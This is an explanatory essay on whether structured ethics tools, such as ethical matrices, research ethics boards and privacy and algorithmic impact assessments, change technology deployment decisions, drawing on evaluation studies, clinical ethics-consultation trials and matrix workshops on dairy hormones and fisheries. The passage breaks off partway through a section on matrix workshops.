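# Do structured ethics deliberation tools change technology deployment decisions?

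## What are structured ethics tools, and what counts as changing a decision?

A structured ethics tool is a fixed form, grid, list of questions or review procedure that makes people consider ethical issues before a decision. Universities and hospitals use these tools on research with human participants, public authorities use them on surveillance systems and automated decisions, and technology companies use them on products they are about to launch. Much of the practice descends from environmental law. *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) traces the impact assessment to the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970. Lawmakers and companies later copied the format for privacy, human rights, police technology and, most recently, algorithms.

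People disagree about whether the tools change what organisations build and deploy. Part of the disagreement comes from treating very different procedures as one thing. A workshop grid and a committee with a legal veto, for example, share little beyond the intention behind them.

### Five families of tool

Stakeholder matrices and canvases are worksheets for a discussion. The best known is the ethical matrix, a table with affected groups as rows and ethical principles as columns, which the bioethicist Ben Mepham introduced in 1994 for questions about food and farming. *Ethical Matrix Manual* (Mepham, Kaiser and colleagues, 2006) describes the standard version, in which the columns are wellbeing, autonomy and fairness, and the rows might be dairy farmers, consumers, cows and the surrounding plants and wildlife. An advisory committee, a company or a workshop of invited participants fills in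 the cells, often while the technology is still a proposal. Some groups score each effect from −2 to +2, though Mepham and colleagues call adding up the scores "a serious misuse" because the cells do not carry equal weight. A canvas is less structured, usually a single page of boxed prompts. The results go to whoever convened the exercise, and taking part does not give anyone the power to refuse a technology. The Food Ethics Council's *Ethical Matrix* (2019) presents the method as an aid to deliberation, not a substitute for it.

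A research ethics board is a committee that must approve research on people before it starts. It is called an institutional review board in the US and a research ethics committee in the UK. Under the US rules in the eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations, a board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. After reviewing the researcher's application, it may approve the study, require changes or reject it. University officials can block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot allow one to proceed without the board's approval. Under the same rules, members should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy. A board could therefore check whether volunteers in a face-matching experiment had given proper consent without considering how the police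 would use a working system.

A privacy impact assessment is a written analysis of how a system uses personal data, its risks and the planned safeguards. The European Union's version, under the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), is the data protection impact assessment. The organisation in charge of the data writes it before processing starts, with advice from its data protection officer if it has one. Large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places always requires an assessment. Often no outsider has to read it. According to *Prior Consultation*, by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, an organisation must generally consult the regulator only when it cannot reduce a high risk with safeguards. The regulator then has up to eight weeks, extendable by six, to give written advice, and it can ban the processing.

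An algorithmic impact assessment is a written analysis of the likely effects of an automated system, usually made before use and sometimes scored. Canada requires one for automated decisions in its federal government. The AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, an influential 2018 proposal for public agencies, called for assessment before deployment and again at intervals while the system runs. As the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) outlines the scheme, the agency assesses itself, and outside researchers can then examine the system. The assessment itself gives nobody a veto, so whether any reader can stop the system depends on the law or policy around it.

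Technology companies use checklists during development and reviews before launch. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) classes checklists, assessment frameworks and template policies as procedural tools, which organisations adopt to build ethical considerations into their workflows. Typically a product team fills in a form, colleagues in legal, policy or ethics roles read it, and managers decide. AI companies' version of the pre-launch review is the release review, an internal procedure for deciding whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Outsiders see only what the company publishes or must disclose by law.

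These company procedures have spread. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of industry practitioners, found that toolkits and guidelines were more widely used and responsible AI work had become more professional, but employers' support was still uneven. Wider use does not show that these tools change decisions, however. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and only two used controlled experiments.

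### Which stages the tools cover

*Tooling with ethics in technology* (Goñi, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) examined 127 tools from RRI Tools, an EU-funded online collection built to promote "responsible research and innovation", a policy of making researchers and firms answer for the social consequences of their work. The paper sorts the tools by when people are meant to use them. Sixty-nine are for training or preparation outside any particular project, 54 accompany a project during development, and only three are for use after delivery. One of those three is a quality mark that outside experts award to robots and AI products.

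So more than half of the collection does not bear directly on any single deployment decision, though training may well shape how people choose later. Goñi and colleagues also found that 77 of the 127 tools had no stated ethical framework. Guides were the most common format, and about a fifth of the entries were PDF files, which led the reviewers to warn of a "PDF-ization" of ethics. They searched one mainly European collection between September 2021 and April 2022, and they studied the design of the tools but did not observe anyone using them.

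In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) classified 226 AI governance tools and found that only 36.3% came with any evidence that their usability or effectiveness had been checked. Even a hypothetical case study counted as evidence. Of the tools with such evidence, 59.8% dealt with statistical modelling, 23.2% with deployment, and only 17.1% with what the reviewers call the value proposition, the early question of whether an AI system would improve on what exists. Only 18.3% were for organisational leaders, the people who can cancel a project.

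Certification schemes cover more of the period when a system is in use. Papademas and colleagues examined the 24 trust marks among 938 tools in a catalogue kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They found that the marks concentrated on validation and on monitoring in operation, and covered little of planning and design. A city could find much more help with testing a face matcher for bias than with deciding whether to have one.

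### What can happen to a project under review

Suppose a city plans to buy street cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of photographs of people the police want to find. When the software finds a match, it alerts an officer, who compares the two images before stopping anyone. Under the original plan, the police may add anyone to the watchlist, run the cameras every day and keep images of every face for thirty days. Council staff then complete an impact assessment, and any of six outcomes can follow.

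| Outcome | What the city does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Cancels the purchase | The city has no system |
| Delayed | Waits six months for an accuracy test, then buys the same system | The date |
| Redesigned | Has the supplier delete every face that does not match, at once | The technology |
| Allowed with conditions | Limits the cameras to large events and the watchlist to people wanted on warrants | The use |
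| Described differently | Adds thirty pages on privacy to the assessment and buys the system as planned | The document |
| Left as it was | Files the assessment and buys the system as planned | Nothing |

A substantive change alters the technology, how people use it, or the study, and not just how people describe them. The redesign and the conditions on use qualify, as does cancellation, the most extreme case. The thirty extra pages do not, even if they are thoughtful.

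Some cases are hard to classify. A six-month delay doesn't change the cameras, but it spares residents six months of scanning and gives opponents time to organise, so it should be recorded separately. Conditions are substantive only to the extent that the police follow them, so a warrants-only rule that nobody enforces is a change only on paper. New wording can have a practical effect if people see it in time to act on it, as when a sign at the edge of the camera zone, rather than a sentence in an annex, lets them take another street.

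Specialists in environmental assessment drew a similar distinction decades ago. Cashmore (2004) separates procedural effectiveness, whether an assessment follows the established expectations for how to do one, from substantive effectiveness, whether it achieves its purposes. He notes that researchers had put most of their effort into studying procedural effectiveness. That is understandable, since an outsider can check from the file whether the form is complete, but has to compare the project before and after the assessment to find out whether it changed.

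### Three views of what review achieves

Defenders of review argue that changes are easy to make while a plan is still on paper, and that a reviewer who asks why the police need to store faces for thirty days may get the deletion rule without threatening to refuse anything. They do not usually claim that review stops many projects. In their view, a working system should reject few, because owners fix their projects along the way.

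Environmental assessment offers some support. In a slide presentation on its effectiveness, Cashmore cites a 1993 study by Kobus and Lee, which found that assessment contributed minor changes to project design in 47% of cases and major changes in 11%, but was "very important" to the decision on permission in none. Because minor changes were about four times as common as major ones, a simple count of changed projects would overstate the effect of assessment. These figures suggest that assessment changes projects more often than it determines whether they are permitted, but a 1996 study by Sadler, cited on the same slide, points the other way, with assessment judged "very influential" on permission in 23% of ratings and on redesign in only 14%. These projects also needed someone else's consent, so they are a poor guide to a company reviewing its own software.

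Sceptics point to who fills in the form and when. By the time council staff open the camera assessment, the mayor may have announced the scheme and the supplier may have a draft contract. The staff can answer every question truthfully without changing the plan. This is symbolic compliance, which means adopting the visible forms of a rule while leaving the practice it targets unchanged. Selbst offers an institutional explanation, arguing that only the people building a system know enough to assess it, so any law that demands assessments must leave them discretion. He argues that the profit motive and the wish to avoid liability will influence how they use that discretion. He expects firms, in the short term, to fall short of the aim of considering social impacts early and acting on them.

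Both camps can take the same low rejection rate as support for their view. A redesign doesn't settle the matter either, because a sceptic can reply that the engineers would have made it anyway. To settle it, we would need to know what the city would have decided without the review.

A third view gives less weight to the moment of decision, because impact assessments also leave a record of what the builders knew, tested and chose. Selbst argues that this record can be useful even when firms comply only in part, because regulators can learn from it and write better rules later. Journalists, auditors and courts can use it too, if they can get access to it. Requirements for what is recorded and published differ considerably between types of tool. US research ethics boards must keep minutes with the vote count, the grounds for requiring changes or refusing a study, and a summary of disputed issues.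 The European Union's rules on data protection assessments prescribe the contents in some detail but don't require publication. Keeping a record also carries a risk, because an organisation that expects hostile readers has a reason to write down less.

A British case resembles the invented city. South Wales Police used live face matching at public events on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019. The force compared faces with watchlists of 400 to 800 people and automatically deleted the faces that did not match. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had been near the cameras twice, went to court. According to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020), the judges found the force's data protection impact assessment deficient because the force had written it assuming that its cameras did not infringe the right to private life. They also held that the police had too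 much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to put on the watchlist. The force, they found, had not taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

The written assessment gave Bridges a specific document to challenge, and its failings became one of the three grounds on which he won. He obtained a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully on those three grounds, but the Court of Appeal still considered the use of the cameras proportionate, because the potential benefits were great and the effect on Bridges was minor. The declaration came in August 2020, more than three years after the first deployment, and by then the cameras may have scanned around 500,000 faces.

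## How can anyone tell whether a tool made the difference?

Measuring a review's effect means comparing what an organisation decided with what it would have decided without the review. The second decision, which is never observed, is called the counterfactual. In the face-matching camera case, the city's file can show that the supplier agreed to delete every face that does not match, but not whether the supplier had already planned to do so to save on storage.

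Whether the tool made a difference also depends on what would have taken its place. The assessment made a large difference if the city would otherwise have had no scrutiny at all, but almost none if its lawyers would have raised the same points a month later.

### Why rejection rates mislead

People often judge a review by its rejections, which are easy to count but leave out deterrence. Deterrence happens when owners drop or reshape a project before submission because they expect a review. Suppose a committee reviews 1,000 proposals in a year and rejects 20, or 2%. If the owners of another 100 projects dropped them before submission because they feared the review, then the committee stopped 120 of 1,100 projects, or 10.9%. Its files would contain only 20 of those 120.

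Counting rejections can also overstate the committee's effect. Perhaps nobody was deterred, and 15 of the 20 rejected projects would have failed anyway because they had no funding or did not work. In that case the committee changed the outcome of five projects in 1,000, or 0.5%.

| What the files do not show | Projects stopped by the review | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |
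| Owners dropped 100 more projects for fear of review | 120 of 1,100 | 10.9% |
| 15 of the 20 rejected projects would have failed anyway | 5 of 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Both of these | 105 of 1,100 | 9.5% |

In these invented numbers, the visible rate is 2% in every row, but the highest true rate is more than twenty times the lowest. The estimate of deterrence also needs correcting, because some of the 100 abandoned projects would have been dropped anyway. It is hard to find out how many, because a project that nobody submitted leaves no application to study. Researchers have to ask people why they gave up their ideas, and blaming the ethics committee is a convenient way to explain abandoning a weak one.

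A higher rate also doesn't mean a better committee, because some of the deterred projects may have been harmless or valuable. A falling rejection rate is ambiguous too, since applicants may have learned to design safer projects or simply to write applications that the committee likes. Counts of redesigns are unreliable as well, because project owners might have made some of the changes unprompted.

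### What each study design can show

The easiest way to study a tool is to ask the people who used it. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), for example, used surveys to measure whether group discussions between people and AI agents made participants more aware of ethical issues in technology design and better at reasoning about consequences. The researchers concluded that they did, and one participant said that "just having the chance to discuss ethics makes me more aware". Greater awareness may well contribute to a different decision, but a survey of awareness cannot show whether anyone decided differently. People who have spent time on an exercise also have some reason to say that it was worthwhile.

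Some researchers who rely on self-report are careful about what they conclude from it. In *The significance of ethics reflection groups in mental health care*, staff clearly reported that the discussions had changed how they thought about coercion, which includes secluding and restraining patients. But the researchers urged caution about concluding that the groups had improved care, for instance by reducing coercion. Self-report is more useful when interviewers ask people to name a particular change and then look for it in the software, the contract or the ward records.

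Comparing documents from before and after a review avoids relying on people's memories. A researcher can check what changed between the first proposal and the approved version, or follow AI papers from one submission to the next. But only the text may have changed. Deng and colleagues report that good documentation now counts towards some practitioners' performance targets, so documents may improve because employers reward it. A scandal, a new law or a budget cut between drafts could also explain the changes.

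A comparison group can help account for those outside events. Suppose two police forces each delete non-matching faces in 30% of their camera projects. One force then introduces a compulsory assessment and its share rises to 60%, while the other's rises to 50% without one. In a before-and-after comparison, the assessment appears to add 30 percentage points, but subtracting the second force's 20-point rise leaves only 10. Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences design. It works only if the two forces would otherwise have changed at the same pace, which is doubtful if the first introduced its rule because of a local scandal. Where projects that score above a threshold on an assessment get stricter review, researchers can instead compare projects just above and just below the threshold, provided that staff have not adjusted their answers to stay under it.

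Another approach is to send the same proposal to many reviewers, as researchers have done with research ethics boards. Because the project is identical each time, any difference in the verdicts must come from the reviewers or their procedures. This design is good at detecting inconsistency, but it reveals much less about what would have happened without review, because no version of the project goes ahead unreviewed. If ten boards all demand the same safeguard, the researchers might have included it anyway, and if the boards disagree, the comparison doesn't show which of them improved the study.

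Case histories reconstruct a single decision from emails, minutes and interviews. A good one can establish that engineers planned to store every face image for thirty days, that a reviewer objected, and that the engineers then rewrote the system and gave the objection as their reason. No other study design gives as much detail about how a review works. But the cases available to outsiders are unusual. Some, like the dispute over South Wales Police's cameras, reach a court, and others become public because a company is proud of them or an employee is angry. A well-documented case can prove that a review can change a decision, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens.

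Randomised trials are the most direct way to estimate what would have happened without the tool. Chance determines who uses it, so the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, and a difference too large to be luck can be attributed to the tool. But a trial can miss deterrence. If a company reviews a random half of submitted projects, teams will already have dropped or softened their riskiest ideas in both halves, so the comparison will understate the review's full effect. Teams also talk to one another, so the lessons of a review can spread to projects that did not have one.

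### What researchers have tested so far

Few evaluations of AI ethics tools have tried to find out what would have happened without the tool. In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) listed 243 tools, including checklists, workshop guides, documentation templates and software that tests models for bias. They removed those that were unavailable or did not fit their definition, which left 145, and chose 27 of these to cover a wide range of types and makers. They then analysed 37 publications about these 27 to see how people had evaluated the tools.

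The researchers distinguish a tool's usability, which is how easily its intended users can work with it, from its effectiveness, which is the extent to which using it causes the desired outcome in a given setting. Most of the evaluations concerned usability, and most were small, qualitative laboratory studies. Only four of the 37 publications discussed effectiveness directly. Two reported on the "initial effectiveness" of workshop guides, one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops. A third asserted that a workshop guide had a social impact because it supported discussion effectively, and the fourth observed that user-based measures capture only part of what makes a project succeed.

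A tool can be easy to use and still be ineffective. Many of these tools are meant to interrupt the normal way of building AI systems, but evaluators often judged them by how easily they fitted into it. An assessment form would probably score well on usability if the camera team could finish it in ten minutes, even if it didn't lead them to reconsider anything.

Berman and colleagues also found that evaluators tended to study one person using a tool alone. In one experiment, researchers told participants to act as their team's decision-maker and gave them a colleague's analysis to review. That makes the experiment easier to run, but it leaves out the persuasion that matters most for deployment. An employee who finds a bias in the face matcher still has to convince a manager to delay the launch, and the manager may have promised the city a date.

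The four-in-37 figure comes from a sample chosen for variety, so it is not an estimate for all ethics tools. The search, done in late 2022, covered only public documents, and companies may have better evaluations that they haven't published. Newer reviews have similar findings, though. Kuehnert and colleagues found some validation for 36.3% of tools, a higher share, but that validation was sometimes slight. It consisted of testing the code for some tools and of two hypothetical cases for model cards, which are short documents describing an AI model's purpose and performance.

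Of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' 2026 review, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some studies combining methods. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work. The literature is therefore a good source on what practitioners think of ethics tools and what gets in their way, but it provides poor evidence of whether the products changed. Deng and colleagues call for researchers to follow organisations for longer and to evaluate tools as part of real workflows.

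Healthcare has a longer tradition of testing what it adopts, but its evidence on AI ethics frameworks is also thin. *The real-world impact of artificial intelligence ethics frameworks* (2025) reviewed studies published between January 2014 and January 2025 that reported what happened when healthcare organisations put such frameworks into practice. Of the 1,807 records found, 16 studies qualified: five early tests of guidelines, five case studies, five implementation studies and one comparison of cases. Organisations had used the frameworks to set up governance bodies, review clinical AI before adopting it and audit systems for ethical risks.

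The studies reported changes in process, such as closer compliance with ethical standards, better oversight and more trust in AI. None showed a direct link to patient safety or any other health outcome. Health outcomes are a demanding test of whether ethics review changes decisions, because a hospital that turns down an unreliable diagnostic tool has made a substantive change even if nobody measures its patients' health afterwards. But some of the reported improvements don't amount to a changed decision, since staff can trust an AI system more after a review that altered nothing about it. The review of these studies also found that audits depended on the organisation's cooperation, which limited them.

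This weakness predates AI and also affects research on clinical ethics. In *Evaluating interventions to improve ethical decision making in clinical practice*, Ignatowicz, Slowther and colleagues (2023) looked at how researchers assess ethics teaching and ethics support for clinicians. Most of the measures they found did not assess the quality of ethical decisions in real practice.

### An experiment with a code of ethics

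One of the few randomised tests in computing was of a list of principles rather than a review. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body that presents the code as a basis for ethical decisions. The participants were 63 software engineering students, who received extra course credit, and 105 American software developers with at least five years' experience.

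Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told 34 students and 56 professionals that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the other 29 students and 49 professionals that the ACM code was the backbone, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios on matters such as collecting user data, being honest with customers and reporting wrongdoing. Most came from dilemmas that programmers had posted on an online forum. For each scenario, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

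The code made no statistically significant difference to how either students or professionals answered any vignette. The researchers tracked students' visits to the page containing the full code. Two students had neither opened it nor spent at least thirty seconds on the company description, and excluding them did not change the result.

The experiment could have missed a moderate effect. On the question about user data, 59% of the professionals who saw the code chose the second option, compared with 46% of those who did not. With groups of this size, a gap on a single question would have to reach about 19 points to be distinguishable from chance, and more after correcting for the number of questions. Some vignettes also left little room for improvement. Only one of the 63 students said they would download company code to a personal drive to work at home.

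McNamara and colleagues noticed a different pattern in responses to a vignette based on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software reduced a car's pollution only during official tests. None of the 19 students who later mentioned the scandal had said they would build such software, whereas 12 of the other 44 had. The researchers suggest that reminding developers of notorious cases might work better than giving them a code of ethics. But students were not randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who follow such news may differ in other ways.

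The experiment is limited evidence about technology deployment. Participants answered in private, with no deadline or manager and nothing at stake, and the experiment measured only what they said they would do. It also compared the code with a general appeal to ethical standards, so both groups had some encouragement to behave well. Most importantly, the code does not require anyone to answer questions about a particular project, and nobody checked how participants had applied it. The result is a reason to doubt that handing developers a set of principles will change their choices, but it is much weaker evidence against a review in which a colleague reads the plan and can ask for a different one. McNamara and colleagues also cite earlier studies from other fields, several of which found fewer unethical choices when people had a code, while others found no significant effect.

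### Trials of ethics consultation in intensive care

Hospitals have tested ethics procedures on real decisions. In an ethics consultation, a trained consultant or a committee helps clinicians, patients and relatives work through a difficult case. Schneiderman and colleagues (2003) ran a randomised trial with 551 patients in adult intensive care units at seven US hospitals. Each patient's care had led, or was about to lead, to a conflict over values, such as a disagreement over whether to continue aggressive treatment or move to comfort care. They assigned 278 patients to the offer of a consultation and 273 to usual care.

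The consultant explained the disagreement in plain ethical terms and went over the medical facts, the patient's known or likely wishes and the expected quality of life. The discussion drew on hospital policy, law and published ethical guidance. The consultant then helped carry out whatever the parties agreed on, or looked for ways to settle any remaining disagreement.

Among patients who died before leaving hospital, those in the ethics consultation group spent less time on treatment that was unlikely to help them. Nanavaty's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial* reports that they averaged 8.66 days in hospital, against 11.62 under usual care, 6.42 days in intensive care, against 7.86, and 6.52 days on a ventilator, against 8.22. These differences were statistically significant, but the difference in days of artificial feeding and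 hydration (7.36 against 8.38) was not. Death rates were similar in the two groups, and *Ethics consultations reduce time and procedures in intensive care* (2004) reports that the consultations did not alter outcomes for survivors.

This trial is good evidence that a structured ethical discussion can change a consequential decision, because the usual-care group provides a comparison without one. The main caution is that the headline results cover only patients who died, and they died after the random assignment. If consultations affected who died, the comparison would be unreliable, though the similar death rates make that less of a worry.

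A later trial that Schneiderman co-authored found no such effect. Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues (2013), in *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU*, assigned patients who had spent at least five days in intensive care at a San Francisco hospital to usual care or to a nine-step ethics process, which began before anyone had recognised a conflict. The ethics group had 174 patients and the control group had 210. Among those who died, the average hospital stay was 23 days with the process and 21 without, and both groups spent an average of 11 days in intensive care. The groups also did not differ significantly in costs, days of treatment, or patients' and providers' views of the quality of care.

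The two trials fit the idea that ethics review works when there is a disagreement to resolve and adds little when everyone must go through it. They do not establish it, because they also differed in their hospitals, patients and dates. The second trial compared only 108 deaths, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

Cochrane's *Can ethical case interventions improve healthcare?*, a 2019 systematic review, found four randomised trials of ethics consultation, with 1,165 intensive care patients in all. The reviewers judged the trials' risk of bias to be moderate or high. They wanted to know whether consultation reduced moral distress and conflict over decisions, involved patients more, or improved their quality of life. None of the trials measured these outcomes directly, and the reviewers concluded that they could not say with certainty whether consultation worked.

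The favourable trial is encouraging for technology review, but its numbers can't be applied there. The consultants joined a dispute among people who could change the patient's treatment that same day and who shared at least one standard, the patient's own wishes. A product launch involves many teams over many months, the people it will affect are usually absent, and the organisation running the review often stands to profit from approval. Intensive care also provides hundreds of broadly similar decisions and an outcome that can be measured in days.

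Some specialists doubt that trials are suitable even for clinical ethics, because consultations vary so much and people disagree about what a good result is. In *Clinical ethics consultations*, Bell, Salis and colleagues (2022) reviewed 48 studies and found widely differing methods and few validated measures. They still argue that researchers can define the procedure, agree on outcomes and compare the procedure with usual care, as they do for other complex treatments. A technology company could do the same by randomly choosing which of its lower-risk products receive a full ethics review, then comparing how long each product keeps personal data, which features it includes and when it launches.

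The first obstacle to a trial would be the number of products it needs. If teams make a substantive change to 30% of products without the review and 40% with it, the company would need about 350 products in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the smallest effect in the worked example above, a rise from 15 to 20 failed projects per 1,000, would take nearly 11,000 in each group. Such a trial would take years at most companies, and Berman and colleagues point out that both the tools and the way developers work keep changing, so the review at the end might not be the one the company set out to test.

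## Do stakeholder matrices and ethics canvases change what groups decide?

Stakeholder matrices and ethics canvases can't block a decision, so they can change one only by changing what people notice and argue for. Published accounts describe many useful discussions and several rewritten tables, but very few decisions that anyone has traced to the tools. The clearest cases rest on brief remarks by two interviewees.

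### How an ethical matrix works

Ben Mepham designed the ethical matrix for people who knew something about biotechnology but had little training in ethics. As Cotton explains in *Ethical Tools* (2014), Mepham started from four principles that the ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had proposed for health care: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's own choices (autonomy), and justice. He merged the first two into wellbeing, kept autonomy, and later changed "justice" to "fairness".

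Each of the three principles represents a tradition in moral philosophy. Wellbeing represents utilitarianism, the view that we should judge actions by the total good they produce. Autonomy represents Immanuel Kant's view that we must treat others as ends in themselves, and fairness represents John Rawls's theory of justice. All three are prima facie principles, so each holds unless another consideration outweighs it in a particular case.

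Organisers first choose the rows. A group gets its own row if its interests matter for their own sake and the technology affects it differently from the other groups. Farmers and consumers therefore get separate rows, even though farmers are also consumers. The organisers then state what each principle means for each group. For example, fairness for consumers means affordable food, and autonomy for cows means the freedom to graze and mate.

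Participants next compare the present situation with the one they expect if the technology goes ahead. In each cell they record the evidence and whether the technology would respect or infringe the principle. Finally they weigh the effects against one another, and each person gives an overall judgement. For a licensing question, Mepham and colleagues suggest a form whose options include qualified approval and firm rejection.

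A workshop lasts a day or two and takes about three months to prepare. In a "top-down" workshop, the organisers fill in the matrix cells in advance, which keeps the discussion focused but can look undemocratic. In a "bottom-up" workshop, the participants fill them in, but they may misunderstand the method or use it to justify a view they already hold.

### A worked example: a hormone for dairy cows

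Bovine somatotrophin (bST) is a hormone made by genetically engineered bacteria. Injecting it into dairy cows every two weeks raises milk yields by 12–15% on average. The United States licensed bST in 1994, while the European Union extended its moratorium on the hormone indefinitely in 1999. This table condenses the analysis by Mepham and colleagues.

| Affected group | Wellbeing | Autonomy | Fairness |
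|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy farmers | Some US users made more profit, but others seem to have lost money | Farmers can adopt a new technology, but some may feel forced to | Farmers who avoid bST can label their milk, but at their own expense |
| Consumers | EU experts saw possible risks from a growth factor in the milk; a UN committee saw no significant risk | Most US milk has no label, so buyers cannot choose | No clear effect on prices |
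| Dairy cows | More disease, including udder infections and lameness; manufacturers say medicines can treat it | Lameness and less grazing may restrict normal behaviour | Some people think it treats cows as mere instruments; others see accepted practice |
| Plants and wildlife | Fewer cows could mean less pollution, but bigger farms could concentrate it | Bigger farms could reduce biodiversity | Less methane, but more reliance on fossil fuels |

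The table covers more than an ordinary safety review. A regulator who looked only at food safety would fill in only one of its twelve cells.

Mepham and colleagues wrote this analysis to make sense of the two decisions, and they do not suggest that either government used a matrix. Neither government presented its decision as an ethical one, but the manual reconstructs the case that each side's supporters would probably make, since "hardly anybody admits to acting unethically". The same twelve cells can support either a licence or a ban. Supporters of the licence would cite farmers' freedom to innovate, the economic benefits and the view that vets can treat the extra disease, while supporters of the ban would cite pain and disease in cows, the possible risk to human health and consumers' lack of choice.

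A British research council funded a study of bST that used the matrix between 1997 and 2000. The EU made its decision during that period, but Mepham and colleagues do not link it to the study.

### Why the matrix gives no verdict

The cells have no fixed weights, so people who agree on every score can still disagree on the decision. Suppose two members of an advisory committee both give bST +1 for farmers' income, +1 for farmers' freedom, +1 for lower methane emissions, −2 for cows' health and 0 everywhere else. One member counts every cell equally, which is also a choice of weights, gets a total of +1 and favours a licence. The other counts cows' health double, gets −1 and favours a ban.

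More evidence would not settle their argument, though it might have helped in the real dispute, where experts also disagreed about the growth factor in the milk. People who accept the same facts can still weigh harms and benefits differently. Many think the duty not to harm cows is much stronger than the duty to improve their lives, so a −1 and a +1 in the same cell need not cancel out.

The matrix also covers only the alternatives that someone has put into the comparison, so a technology can look better than present practice and still be worse than an option nobody listed. A city that compares face-matching cameras with no cameras, for example, won't learn whether it should hire more officers instead.

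Supporters do not see the lack of a verdict as a defect. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, says such frameworks are meant to make ethical assessment more transparent and methodical. The two members of the invented committee would at least know that they disagreed about how much cows' health matters, and not about farmers' income. They could then look for a condition both accept, such as a limit on disease rates in treated herds. That would be a substantive change, but someone would still have to propose it and someone else enforce it.

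### Attempts to add a rule for reaching a conclusion

Some users have tried to reach a verdict with the matrix by voting. *Evaluating the 'Ethical Matrix' as a Radioactive Waste Management Deliberative Decision-Support Tool* (Cotton, 2009) describes a proposal by Gamborg for decisions about forests. Spokespeople make the case for each affected group, and then everyone present marks each cell to show whether the plan would uphold the principle, violate it or make no difference. The organisers combine the answers into a verdict.

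Cotton objects that the public can only vote on a table somebody else designed. He also cites Schroeder and Palmer's objection, in *Technology assessment and the 'ethical matrix'*, that counting upheld and infringed principles is a utilitarian procedure. Counting favours the values of the many over those of the few, although the matrix is supposed to give other moral traditions equal standing.

Another option is to fix the weights in advance. Some groups agree that animal welfare, for example, is "very important" before they look at any effects, while others leave all weighing to the end. Setting weights early makes it harder to adjust them to suit a preferred answer, but people then have to choose them before they know what is at stake. Cotton argues that ranking the principles puts some above others arbitrarily. But he also quotes Whiting, who applied the matrix to the transport of cattle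 too sick or injured to stand, as saying that with free choice of weights "almost any ethical evaluation can be supported".

Norwegian researchers have relied more on procedure. In their approach, no principle automatically overrides another, but a group can still reach a justified conclusion if the right people take part and test one another's arguments. According to the Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees' *Methods for ethical assessment*, the country's whole committee system is based on a similar idea, that a broad group of researchers, laypeople and ethicists makes better ethical assessments than experts alone. Forsberg and Kaiser applied the matrix to planning for nuclear accidents and, according to Cotton, concluded that a justified and publicly acceptable decision depends on involving stakeholders.

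A procedural rule avoids arbitrary weights, but it makes the choice of participants crucial. Cotton asks what entitles unelected stakeholders to act as "moral judges" for everyone else. A fair discussion can also leave the participants divided, and then the authority that commissioned it is free to choose.

### Fisheries, salmon and polluted land

In 1999 Norway's research ethics committee for science and technology began an ethical assessment of the country's fisheries for the year 2020, working with the fishermen's association and the national research council. Kaiser and Forsberg, in *Assessing Fisheries*, say the project was meant to provide a basis for debate before important decisions on long-term strategy. The team wrote scenarios for the industry's future and held a two-day "value workshop", where people from different stakeholder groups evaluated the options with an ethical matrix.

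Talks with fishermen, consumers and other groups expanded the matrix from four rows to seven, including rows for future generations and other users of the sea and coast. The talks also led to dignity replacing autonomy, and for fishermen dignity meant control over their work and respect for their occupation. Kaiser and Forsberg found a tension between letting participants shape the exercise and keeping it faithful to ethical theory.

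Their paper is about the method, not its conclusions on fishing. Kaiser also co-wrote the 2006 manual, which describes the workshop but records no effect on fisheries policy and does not report whether anyone's views changed.

Kaiser and colleagues later compared two ways of running a workshop on genetically modified fish. According to Cotton, nine experts worked with a ready-made matrix, while a group of laypeople helped write their own. The experts complained of too little time, gaps in their knowledge and too narrow a range of participants, but all of them said the matrix had helped. The laypeople replaced autonomy with dignity and added the research community as a fifth affected group. Cotton reports what participants thought of the tool and how they altered it, but not whether anyone changed their mind about the fish.

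Only one of these exercises was meant to inform a specific pending decision. In 2004 the Norwegian group used a matrix to assess salmon engineered to grow faster, to support a decision by the Ethical Council on Patent Issues. A simplified version of the matrix listed quicker harvests and lower use of expensive resources as benefits for fish farmers. Most of the negative entries concerned the fish and the environment, including possible deformities, weaker resistance to disease and harm to wild stocks. Mepham and colleagues, writing two years later, do not say what the council decided or whether the matrix influenced the decision.

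In June 2011, researchers from Nottingham and Bergen held another matrix workshop on genetically modified salmon. The University of Tübingen's *Genetically modified animals for food production* describes the workshop's aim as exploring the social and ethical issues, and mentions no decision that the workshop would inform.

The Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, a British public research funder, wanted to know what people thought of using microbes and plants to clean up polluted land. Researchers ran five focus groups with 39 people: one with five people from campaign groups, one with seven from a national women's organisation, one with eleven from industry and regulators, and two with eight members of the public each. They also held a final workshop with twelve participants.

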